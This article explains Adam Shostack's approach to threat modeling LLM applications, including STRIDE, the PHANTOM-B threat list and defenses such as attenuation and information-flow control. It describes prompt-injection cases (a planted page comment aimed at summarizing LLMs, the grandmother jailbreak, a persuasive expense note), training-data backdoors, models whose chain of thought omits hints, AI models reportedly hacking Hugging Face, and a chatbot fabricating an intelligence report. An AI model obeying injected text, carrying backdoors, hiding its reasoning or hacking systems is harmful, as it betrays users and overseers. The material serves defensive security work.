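# Adam Shostack on threat modeling applications built on large language models

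## Shostack's method and how he describes an LLM system

Threat modeling is the part of security engineering in which people use a consistent method to anticipate what can go wrong with a system. They do it early if they can, because a design is easier to change than a finished product. The practice developed around conventional software, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999. Many programs now include a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the old assumptions don't hold for these programs, because an LLM may give different answers to the same question and can't reliably distinguish the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, has been working out how much of the older practice still applies.

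Shostack spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, where he led the design of version 3 of the SDL Threat Modeling Tool (SDL is Microsoft's process for developing secure software) and created Elevation of Privilege, a card game in which developers look for threats to their own system. His textbook, *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, came out in 2014. He has run a consultancy, Shostack + Associates, since 2016, and he leads the Threat Modeling project at OWASP, a nonprofit software security community. He sells threat modeling courses. Shostack + Associates (2026) scheduled a four-day training, partly on LLMs, for 1 to 4 August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference, and his talk on threat modeling LLMs for the morning of 5 August.

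### The four questions, STRIDE and data flow diagrams

Shostack's work on AI sits inside an outline that he calls the Four Question Framework. He arrived at the wording between 2006 and 2014, by the account of Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. Suppose a shop is adding a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders. The four questions, with one possible answer to each, would be:

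- What are we working on? A chatbot that looks up a customer's orders.
- What can go wrong? It tells one customer about another customer's order.
- What are we going to do about it? Make the order database check who is asking, so that nothing depends on the chatbot's discretion.
- Did we do a good job? Log in as two different customers and try it, then ask the team whether the exercise was worth the time.

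Shostack is particular about how the questions are phrased. He changed "you" in an early version to "we" because "you" sounded like a consultant addressing a client. He also warns against "What are we building?", which can lead a team to analyze the whole product, including parts that nobody plans to touch. "Working on" directs attention to what is changing now, where a proposed fix has some chance of getting done. The third question allows answers other than a fix, since a team can accept a risk, pass it to somebody else or drop the feature. The fourth began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we file the bugs) and now also covers whether people would choose to do it again. He argues for threat modeling as a whole by analogy with carpentry, where you measure twice because wood cut too short is expensive to replace, but he gives no figures for software.

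Most of the specialist technique is for answering the second question. When Shostack coached product teams at Microsoft, his group at first simply asked developers to brainstorm threats. He wrote at the time that this worked "a lot better with some structure". The structure was STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg had invented it by 1999, according to the chapter *STRIDE* in Shostack's 2014 book. The definitions and examples below follow the chart Shostack gave to Microsoft's developers.

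| Threat | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a person or thing | A site pretends to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Someone modifies data or code | An attacker alters a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Someone denies having done something | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches someone without authorization to see it | A company's customer list appears on a web site |
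| Denial of service | Users lose service or get a worse one | An attacker crashes a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains capabilities without authorization | A remote internet user runs commands on the machine |

To answer the first question, threat modelers usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows the components of a system, the data that moves between them, and the boundaries where the system should check or limit what passes. The shop's diagram would have an arrow from the customer to a web server, another from the server to the LLM, and a third from the LLM to the order database. A line across the first arrow would mark where data arrives from the internet. Shostack also accepts a state machine or a message sequence diagram if it gets a team to agree on what it is making.

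An example in Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), his January post on Microsoft's new guidance for machine learning, shows most clearly what a drawing adds. One attack in the guidance adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies it as abnormal instead of normal. Shostack sketched the system around such a model and disagreed with Microsoft's claim that the attacker needs no special privileges. Even an attacker who has a copy of the image must get the altered version back into the clinical image store, and writing to that store requires privileges. The alteration is also simply tampering, the T in STRIDE.

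Shostack admitted in the same post that he did not expect analysts who relied on STRIDE to discover this kind of attack unless they had special training. Analysts could classify the attack under STRIDE once they knew about it, but STRIDE was a poor way to find it. He left open whether the new attacks belonged under STRIDE's six headings, an approach he was then trying out in online classes, or needed a model of their own.

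### From the 2020 posts to PHANTOM-B

Shostack (2014) had already included adversarial machine learning in a survey of experimental methods in *Experimental Approaches*, a chapter of the textbook. In February 2020, after the Microsoft post, he reviewed a list of 78 machine learning risks from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Shostack (2020), in *Threat Model Thursday*, wrote that the list seemed to him more like a library than a mnemonic or prompt, a distinction he would return to. A team can consult a list of 78 risks but will not remember them all in a design meeting.

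His next contribution was *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a set of sketches on the Shostack + Associates blog. The post is undated, but its place on the blog puts it in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Shostack had noticed that people who talked about "threat modeling machine learning" were often talking about different things, and two of the diagrams separate these. One shows threats to a model, such as prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) or theft of the model itself. The other shows a threat from a model, in which somebody asks it to write an email and it produces a phishing message. In that case the model is working as its user wants, and the victim is a third party who may not appear on the model owner's diagram.

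The remaining three diagrams show where training data comes from. Shostack drew the left side of each identically so that the differences on the right would stand out. One is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post racist messages. His diagram shows what he calls "racist garbage" passing from Twitter into the model with no data quality process in between. He says the mechanism is probably wrong in detail, since Microsoft did not retrain a whole model every time someone mentioned Tay. He wanted people to see the missing step, and a team can look for the same gap in a diagram of its own system.

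Shostack has also given talks on using LLMs as a tool for threat modeling. According to the abstract in TheTVDB's *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), his presentation at the hacker conference DEF CON on 9 August 2024 was about how LLMs can help people threat model, and what works and what doesn't, rather than about threats to LLMs. On 5 February 2026 he covered both topics in a talk to the Seattle chapter of ISC2, a professional association for security staff. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* advertised that talk as treating LLMs as "friend and foe".

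PHANTOM-B, his list of eight threats for LLMs, followed that summer in a white paper dated July 2026. He presented it at Black Hat on 5 August and at DEF CON that weekend. A second edition of the textbook, now subtitled *Designing for Security in an AI World*, is due on 2 February 2027 with two new chapters on LLMs. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* lists PHANTOM-B among the pieces in which he tried out ideas for the book.

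### What are we working on, when it includes an LLM?

Before anyone can list threats to "our AI", somebody has to say what that phrase refers to. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a post from about early 2025, gives a way of doing so. An organization can run an LLM in three ways:

- train its own model and then deploy it;
- operate a model that somebody else trained, for instance one from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models;
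- call a model on a provider's computers through an API, a programming interface.

AI bears on security in four scenarios. Attackers use it, for example, to write phishing campaigns or fake videos. Defenders use it to filter spam or catch fraud. Businesses put it into products to earn money. Developers use it to write software, or to secure software they have written. The three ways and four scenarios make twelve combinations, and Shostack claims that the right security questions depend on which of the twelve a project is in.

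The post works through only a few of these scenarios. One is using AI for business value, as in a chatbot for customers. If the company operates the model itself, it has to supply the safety tools, because nobody else will. If it calls a provider's model, it has to worry about the information that leaves the company in every call. The product can look identical to the customer in both cases. Offense changes in a similar way. Someone who wants to train a model for attacks needs a dataset of successful attacks, whereas someone who calls a commercial model has to get past its provider's safety tools. A scenario can also affect systems that contain no AI. Shostack says that AI for offense changes how you threat model authentication, which seems plausible for any bank that recognizes its customers by their voices.

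The grid is partly a complaint about other people's advice. Shostack thinks most guidance on AI risk isn't worth the time it takes to read, and his first objection is that it is unclear about which scenario it addresses. He also objects to recommending tasks that nobody will carry out, such as "Regularly monitor and review the LLM outputs", which he says businesses will not in practice pay for. These are a consultant's impressions, and he gives no count to support them. The grid is useful whether or not he is right about the rest of the field, since it takes a team a minute to find its own cell, but most of the cells are still left for the reader to fill in.

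A team that has identified its project's cell still needs a diagram. Shostack (2026) gives a small example in *PHANTOM-B*. It shows a client at a customer's company calling "our product", which consists of a front end and a component named Llama that runs the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, come from Hugging Face, where the diagram also places the training. This is the second way of running an LLM, operating a model that somebody else trained. Shostack says ordinary data flow diagrams can show systems like this without new symbols.

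STRIDE applies to everything in the diagram. A team would ask whether somebody could impersonate the client, or replace the weights file with a doctored one during the download from Hugging Face. PHANTOM-B also applies to two parts, the front end and Llama. Shostack does not say why the front end is included, but presumably it is because it assembles the prompts and passes on the answers. Training is outside the PHANTOM-B area, even though "training issues" is one of the eight threats. This makes sense for the team, because it cannot change what went into the weights, but it can choose a different model and has to deal with whatever that model does inside the product.

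### The eight threats and how to use them

PHANTOM-B is for people who call an LLM, whether it runs on their own hardware or a provider's. Shostack leaves out threats to those who train models. The letters stand for:

- Prompt injection: text makes the LLM follow an attacker's instructions.
- Hallucination: the output conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense.
- Anthropomorphization: people credit the LLM with human traits, such as intent or guilt, and rely on them.
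- Non-explainability: nobody can give the real reason for an answer or an action.
- Training issues: bad data, there by accident or because somebody planted it, affects what the model does.
- Over-reliance: people accept or act on the output without adequate checks.
- Missing security engineering: the team neglects the ordinary security work that the product needs anyway.
- Biases: the output leans in a way that is unacceptable for the use in question, for instance by race or gender.

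This list is unusual compared with STRIDE, whose six threats are mostly things an adversary does. Hallucination and over-reliance can happen without one, and anthropomorphization is a mistake by the people building or using the product. Before the conference, Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Associates blog (2026) that what goes wrong with LLMs "seems to be a little different than attacks", and he wanted the list to cover the properties that traditional security models miss. The seventh threat is the exception, a catch-all that sends the team back to STRIDE and the rest of its usual process.

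The list covers only the second of the four questions. Shostack deliberately left out defenses because others cover them and because they change faster than the threats do. He compares PHANTOM-B to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job well and does not zoom. A team goes through each LLM in its diagram and looks for ways each threat could occur there. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says this takes under an hour for any LLM deployment. He also describes the tool as validated with large cloud companies and banks and grounded in cognitive psychology. The white paper reports no trial and cites no psychology, so for now the time figure is the developer's own estimate. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) says that the company tried the list on its own projects before taking it to clients, and that earlier versions were not good enough to release. PHANTOM-B is free to use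 under a Creative Commons license, but the course and printed wallet cards cost money.

Shostack asks people to treat the eight threats as prompts, not categories. A prompt helps a team move from a general threat to a specific one. "Over-reliance" leads the shop's developers to ask what their chatbot decides unaided, and they may notice that it can issue refunds without human review. The list works badly for classifying threats, because one problem can fit several categories. If a product review contains hidden text that makes the chatbot refund a stranger, that is prompt injection, but it is also over-reliance, since no person has to approve the refund, and arguably missing security engineering too. Choosing among these labels could take a long time and would not make the refund any safer. Shostack compares the threats to genres of music, which help people make sense of new songs even when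 a song belongs to two of them. He does suggest one use close to classification, which is to ask at the end whether the team has found at least one of each threat. That seems harmless as a check for blind spots, as long as nobody invents a threat to fill a gap.

The white paper gives teams nine starting questions to ask about each LLM component. Eight match the threats represented by the eight letters, including "Are we anthropomorphizing?" and when the team will have to explain the output, and to whom. The ninth is whether the team controls what data the LLM can reach and where that information can end up. It comes between the questions on missing security engineering and on biases, and Shostack does not say which letter it belongs to. It fits best under missing security engineering, because STRIDE already includes information disclosure. But someone working from the eight words alone would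 get no direct reminder of it, and in the shop's case it is the question most likely to help the team discover that the chatbot tells one customer about another's order.

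## Prompt injection, untrusted input and boundaries

Prompt injection comes first in PHANTOM-B. Shostack explains that "input is confused with code." Programs had this fault long before LLMs. The best-known case is SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a customer types as their name into a SQL command. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead can change the command, and perhaps read everybody's orders.

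Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder only as a name to search for, so if a customer types SQL, the search finds no match.

An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A shop's chatbot receives the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the parts that are only data, and companies train models to treat marked text that way, but nothing guarantees that a model will. For this reason, Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable".

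In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the same account of the mechanism but thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it encourages web developers to expect a fix like the parameterized query. He would rather treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

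The attacker's text can reach the model in several ways. In direct injection, the attacker types it into the chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, an image or a document for an LLM to read. Shostack's website has a harmless example, a comment asking any LLM that summarizes the page to mention that "Adam Shostack's trainings are amazing". The person who asked for the summary may never see the comment. A multi-stage injection spreads the attack over several messages, which gets it past many filters, presumably because no single message looks bad enough to block.

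Many people know prompt injection from jokes, such as the chatbot that gives out a recipe for napalm because somebody's grandmother supposedly used to teach it. Shostack compares these to "popping calc", the tradition among security researchers of opening the calculator on a Windows machine to prove they can run their own code. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it shows that they could have run something else. The silly chatbot answer similarly shows that the LLM has failed to judge whether its own input is safe. The damage is "literally only bounded by what the LLM can do". A chatbot that only writes text can embarrass a shop, which could also lose money if the chatbot issues refunds.

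In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a Black Hat talk from the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler turns this into an exercise for any data flow diagram. A team replaces each model in the diagram with an attacker and asks what the attacker could do from there. Brauchler's rule is that developers can trust an LLM exactly as much as its least trusted input.

### Boundaries, with less about trust

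If a model can't reliably keep instructions apart from data, something outside it has to limit what goes in and what comes out. Threat modelers have traditionally marked the places where this happens on their diagrams as "trust boundaries". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, posted on 27 August, Shostack (2026) explains why he now prefers "boundary". Some of his students got stuck on what "trust" meant and stayed stuck, whereas developers already know what a boundary is. The post previews a chapter, still titled "Trust and Boundaries", from the unpublished second edition of his textbook, so only an outline is available for now.

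Shostack points out that people use "boundary" for three things: a conceptual location, the policy that applies there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. In the shop, the location could be the line between the chatbot and the order database. The policy is that customers see only their own orders, and the technical system is the code that compares the order's owner with the person logged in. Distinguishing the three helps because a team can easily have a location and a policy without a technical system to enforce the policy. If the only enforcement is a sentence in the system prompt telling the chatbot not to reveal other people's orders, an attacker can try to override it with instructions of their own.

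Shostack considers failures of this sort endemic. He partly blames one for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. He also cites the Codecov incident, which didn't involve an LLM. A script in software developers' build pipelines could read their secrets and connect to arbitrary outside computers. He writes that blocking outbound connections would have been fairly simple, but keeping the script away from the secrets may be harder.

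The chapter will also cover how to write code at a boundary, including a section headed "Handle Input Like It's Radioactive" and the practice of doing security checks before business logic. In the post, Shostack mentions the relationship between sanitization and validation but doesn't explain it. In ordinary usage, validation means checking input against a rule and rejecting what fails, while sanitization means altering the input to remove whatever is dangerous. For example, code can easily validate an order number by accepting eight digits and rejecting everything else.

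Neither works well on a customer's complaint, which may legitimately contain almost any English sentence. Brauchler says natural language input cannot be sanitized. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

Attenuation, which means making something less powerful, is more promising for LLM applications because nobody has to recognize the attack. Shostack's example is that programs send each other messages instead of shell scripts (files of commands), because a script would give the sender too much power. Brauchler applies a similar idea to a shopping assistant. To help a customer buy a raincoat, the assistant has to read product reviews, which anybody can write. One model reads them and passes only a product identifier to a second model, which can make purchases but never sees the reviews. A hostile review might still get the wrong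 coat recommended, but an instruction in it to buy a hundred copies of a book can't reach the second model.

### The expense claim

Shostack gives the example of an expense system in which an LLM processes the claims. An employee who stayed at the Ritz, against company policy, attaches a note about a grandmother who ran a business. She decided that approving the occasional out-of-policy expense was better than arguing about it, because it kept her employees loyal. The note contains no commands, so a filter for suspicious commands would probably miss it. Shostack expects that a 2026 LLM with no other controls would let the claim "sail on through", but he doesn't report having tried it.

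A diagram of this system would have four arrows:

- The employee's note goes to the model. This is untrusted free text from somebody who wants the money.
- The receipt goes to the model. This is also untrusted, since the hotel wrote it and the employee could have edited the file.
- The expense policy goes to the model. The company can trust this text as long as only the finance department can change it.
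- The model's decision goes to the payment system.

Suppose the policy allows $250 a night and the receipt is for $900. If the model can approve payment, the limit exists only as a sentence in its input, alongside the story about the grandmother. Both can affect the model's output. If the output is "approve", the payment system pays, because nothing else in the system checks the amount against the limit.

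Shostack stops there, since PHANTOM-B leaves out defenses. The redesign that follows is an extension of his example and not something he proposes.

The company lets the model recommend payments but not approve them. The model may return only a category from a fixed list, such as "hotel", and either "pay" or "refer". This is attenuation, because it keeps the model's free text out of the payment system. Ordinary code takes the amount from the company card's records and compares it with the limit for the category. A claim over the limit goes to a manager, whatever the model recommended. The grandmother story may still lead the model to answer "pay", but the code holds the payment because 900 is over the limit of 250.

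The note might still persuade the model to file the hotel under client entertainment, which may have a higher limit, so the code should also check the category against the type of merchant on the card record. A private dinner under the limit could still get through. The manager needs to see the receipt itself, because the note may have slanted any summary the model writes. A manager who clicks "approve" without looking leaves the company as exposed as it was at the start.

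David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that leads to much the same design. When an LLM processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Employees can't approve their own expenses, so a model that has read an employee's note shouldn't be able to approve that employee's expenses.

### Can anyone stop injection inside the model?

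"Unsolvable" could mean that nobody can stop a model from following planted text, or that nobody can stop the planted text from doing harm. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, although models have improved. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new attacks to suit the defense it is testing. In its reported results, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense. Adding a filter called PIGuard cut that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks.

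Shostack's Ritz prediction may be too pessimistic about a single crude attempt on a good model, but not about an attacker who can keep trying. Attack success also seems to depend heavily on how much the user leaves to the model. In banking tasks run on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no defense, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the model and 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully.

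*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It is a position paper and has no benchmark of its own. Shostack (2026) recommended it to his readers on 29 October in *Appsec roundup*, but he has a connection to the paper, which thanks him for feedback in its acknowledgments. Still, the view is common in the field. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called injection an "unresolved problem".

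In the June 2026 edition of Shostack + Associates' *Appsec roundup*, Shostack also cites a mathematical argument from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The same paragraph advertises the firm's course on threat modeling AI systems. Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats guardrails as a proof checker and shows that any such checker will be unable to verify some truth about the forbidden prompts.

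Vassilev's proof supports less than NIST's summary suggests. The truth it treats as unverifiable is that no program below a certain length can output a particular prompt. A filter can block that prompt without verifying this. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through. The record of broken filters is therefore better evidence for Shostack's claim than the theorem is. Vassilev also counts approval workflows and infrastructure controls as guardrails, but a prompt can't change the result of a check that compares $900 with $250.

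In its June 2026 announcement, NIST recommends continuing to search for new attacks and update the guardrails, and planning to limit the impact and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

The white paper's conclusion describes the best available defenses as "probabilistic, rather than reliable". That is fair for defenses inside the model, but it overlooks defenses that some researchers build outside the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for agents, which are LLM applications that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a bank's payment service. FIDES is designed on the assumption that injection will sometimes work, and it checks what the agent tries to do next.

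FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, FIDES can put the emails in storage and show the main LLM only a name for each. A second LLM, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the main LLM sends it without reading it. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks whether untrusted text could have influenced the decision to act, and blocks the action if the policy forbids it. A malicious email could still make the summary empty or false, but couldn't make the agent send the user's mail to a stranger.

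Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The undefended agent carried out 152 injected instructions. With the policy checks on, FIDES carried out none. It also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack:

| Tasks | No defense | Policy checks on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
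| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures happened because the defense worked as intended. The user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which looks just like an injection. Other failures came from GPT-4o handling the stored data poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

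In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that comparisons like this one make the undefended agent look better than it should, because companies make such agents ask a human before doing anything important. They built a successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, that tells the model what the policies are so that it can take them into account when planning. A user can also vouch for one email containing ten errands instead of approving each errand separately. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. However, vouching for an email moves the risk to the user, who has to notice any instructions an attacker has planted in it.

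All of this depends on somebody writing the right policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that an agent design called CoDA held the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0% even when the attackers adapted, but the experimenters supplied ideal policies for each task. A policy for the expense system is easy to write because the company already has spending limits and the model does one job. A general assistant gets a new task with every request, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists deriving a correct policy from such requests as an unsolved problem.

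*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes agents running commands in a shell, reports less favorable results for system-level controls. The researchers adapted two of these controls to that setting and tested them with five models. Neither control reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount, while a model trained to resist injection did measurably better than its counterpart without that training. The researchers say their result for the controls applies only to their own adaptations.

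It is hard to draw a security boundary in a shell because many commands can do more than their names suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran a routine network test without approval, and an injected instruction could use that test to send secrets off the developer's machine.

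## The other seven threats, and the incidents he reads through them

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but the shop's chatbot can do damage without one. It might tell a customer that she has sixty days to return a coat when the policy allows thirty. Shostack classifies this as hallucination. His main example is a bibliographic reference that looks right but cites a work that doesn't exist. He also mentions the chatbot advice to put glue on pizza.

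He adds that LLMs are "always hallucinating", because they produce true and false answers by the same process of predicting tokens. Taken literally, this makes the word useless to a team that needs to find the wrong answers. But it helps explain why a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one, and why the customer can't tell from the chatbot's tone that sixty days is a mistake.

The white paper's question for designers is "What if the hallucinations exceed our hopes?" A team could start by identifying which false answers would cost money or hurt somebody. A shop, for example, might then have ordinary code fetch the return period from the written policy, so the chatbot never has to supply the number.

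Shostack also writes that LLMs are "shockingly bad at math", which is wrong about the best models of 2026. In November, four months after the white paper, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

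Most of the hallucination threat remains even without the claim about math. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a made-up step would have failed the check. Nobody has an equivalent checker for most of what a chatbot tells customers. A product may also run a much smaller model than the one that worked on the proof. A team that needs correct sums should test its own model on them, or give the sums to ordinary code.

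### Anthropomorphization and non-explainability

Shostack's next threat is anthropomorphization, and he sees the word "hallucination" as an example, which suggests a mind that has made a mistake. People hope an LLM will feel guilty about a bad answer and avoid giving another. They write "Do not do X" in the prompt because a person would obey. Shostack speculates that mentioning X might make X more likely.

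Asking "Are we anthropomorphizing?" takes little time, and in the shop it might reveal a system prompt that appeals to the chatbot's respect for customers' privacy, with nothing else protecting their orders. Shostack also objects to calling models "agentic" or saying that they reason, since such words may mislead a company's own staff. That seems stricter than the security argument requires, because a developer can say that a model reasons, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps, without expecting it to have a conscience.

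Non-explainability matters most when an LLM makes decisions about people. If it screens résumés, the company needs to be able to say why one applicant got through and another didn't. If it reads X-rays for cancer, somebody has to say what led to the diagnosis. Shostack avoids asking the LLM for the explanation, because it will make up something plausible. Running it again may not help, since the second run can produce different text. So the team should work out early when it will have to justify an output, and to whom.

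On the Shostack + Associates blog in October, he cited Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) on this point. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before answering. The researchers slipped hints into test questions and found that models that used a hint often didn't mention it in that text. Shostack summarizes this by saying that chain of thought "is not an accurate reflection of model calculations". That is a good reason for a company not to give the chain of thought as its official grounds for rejecting an applicant. The text still has some value as evidence, since models sometimes did mention the hints.

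For refunds, the shop can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code apply the thirty-day limit, since it can then cite the limit as the explanation. Résumé screening is harder to reduce to rules like that, and a company that can't otherwise explain its choices may have to leave them to people.

### Training issues and biases

For training issues, Shostack wants a team to ask what happens if the data has quality problems, accidental or deliberate. A model's developer may collect jokes and errors from Reddit along with everything else. An attacker may also poison the data by planting bad documents. Shostack says this takes roughly 250 documents "across a very wide variety of model sizes and training data".

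His figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

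This is strong evidence that the number stays roughly constant over that range. It is weaker evidence for the threat as Shostack describes it, "when this phrase appears, do this", because gibberish may be easier to teach than a useful malicious action. Souly and colleagues leave that question open, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

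They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own chat transcripts is therefore exposed to poisoning, because its customers write half of every transcript. PHANTOM-B doesn't cover this risk because it is only for callers.

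Biases often come from training data too, but Shostack treats them as a separate threat from poison. Poison can have much broader effects, and an attacker can make it act only under particular conditions. A bias is a statistical lean away from some baseline. It is usually unintentional, and people may disagree about whether it exists. His example is a model that portrays a board of directors as white men. Someone might defend the picture by saying that boards commonly are white men, which is an argument about the baseline. Shostack suggests checking how the same model portrays the janitorial staff.

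The two threats overlap, since accidental bad data is a training issue that can also cause bias. The distinction is still useful for testing. A team can test for bias by sending a model the same résumé under many names and comparing the results. That test would probably miss a backdoor, because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the team doesn't know the trigger.

The design question is which biases the model has and whether they are acceptable for the intended use. A bias that hardly matters in a tool for naming paint colors could be illegal in hiring. Shostack thinks the legal risk arises when bias combines with over-reliance, for example when a model favors men and nobody questions its recommendations. He also lists system prompts among the sources of bias, so the company may have caused the bias itself.

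### Over-reliance and the Chinese ship

Shostack distinguishes over-reliance from anthropomorphization by why people accept the output. In over-reliance, they may accept it because checking costs more and takes longer, or because the model lets them avoid responsibility. A manager can know that an LLM is software and still approve two hundred expense claims without reading them. Over-reliance also covers how much power a company gives the model. Shostack asks what decisions the LLM makes, what it controls, and whether this gives attackers more to aim at. For example, a model with administrator access to a computer can do anything an administrator can.

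Some of his evidence comes from courses he teaches on using LLMs for threat modeling. In Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, he describes a student who gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some students got more than 50 pages of output, and he says nobody wanted to review it. When people did, he heard the comment "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!" The white paper also describes a student who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" although it had no boundaries, which the class had already discussed.

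These are anecdotes from a company that sells the course, so it has an interest in reporting favorable comments about it. Shostack doesn't say how much the lists of 20 and 44 overlapped, and two human teams might also have produced quite different lists.

He examines one LLM-written threat model more closely in Shostack + Associates' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*. Claude reviewed a small program and listed the "assets at risk". The list mixed things worth stealing with ways of attacking, and Shostack called the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". He also complained that Claude began with assets and attackers instead of his four questions, which is partly a preference for his own method. He doesn't dispute the five problems Claude found in the code, which included SQL injection and hardcoded secrets. A developer who fixed all five would probably have a safer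 program, but might wrongly conclude that the threat modeling was finished.

Some evidence comes from outside his classes. Defense One (2026) describes a January study in which Wharton researchers found that people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

In September 2026 Shostack applied PHANTOM-B to a much more serious case, which CNN had covered in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

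The claim was false. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts CNN's reporting that an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and gave a made-up conclusion. The analyst didn't notice, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

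Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, blames over-reliance, because the analyst had apparently not checked the key facts. He thinks recognizing this threat in advance could have led to a checkpoint. The analyst might use a checklist to confirm that they have verified the main facts and are willing to stand behind the report's recommendations. The analyst or the commander might also ask "what here came from AI".

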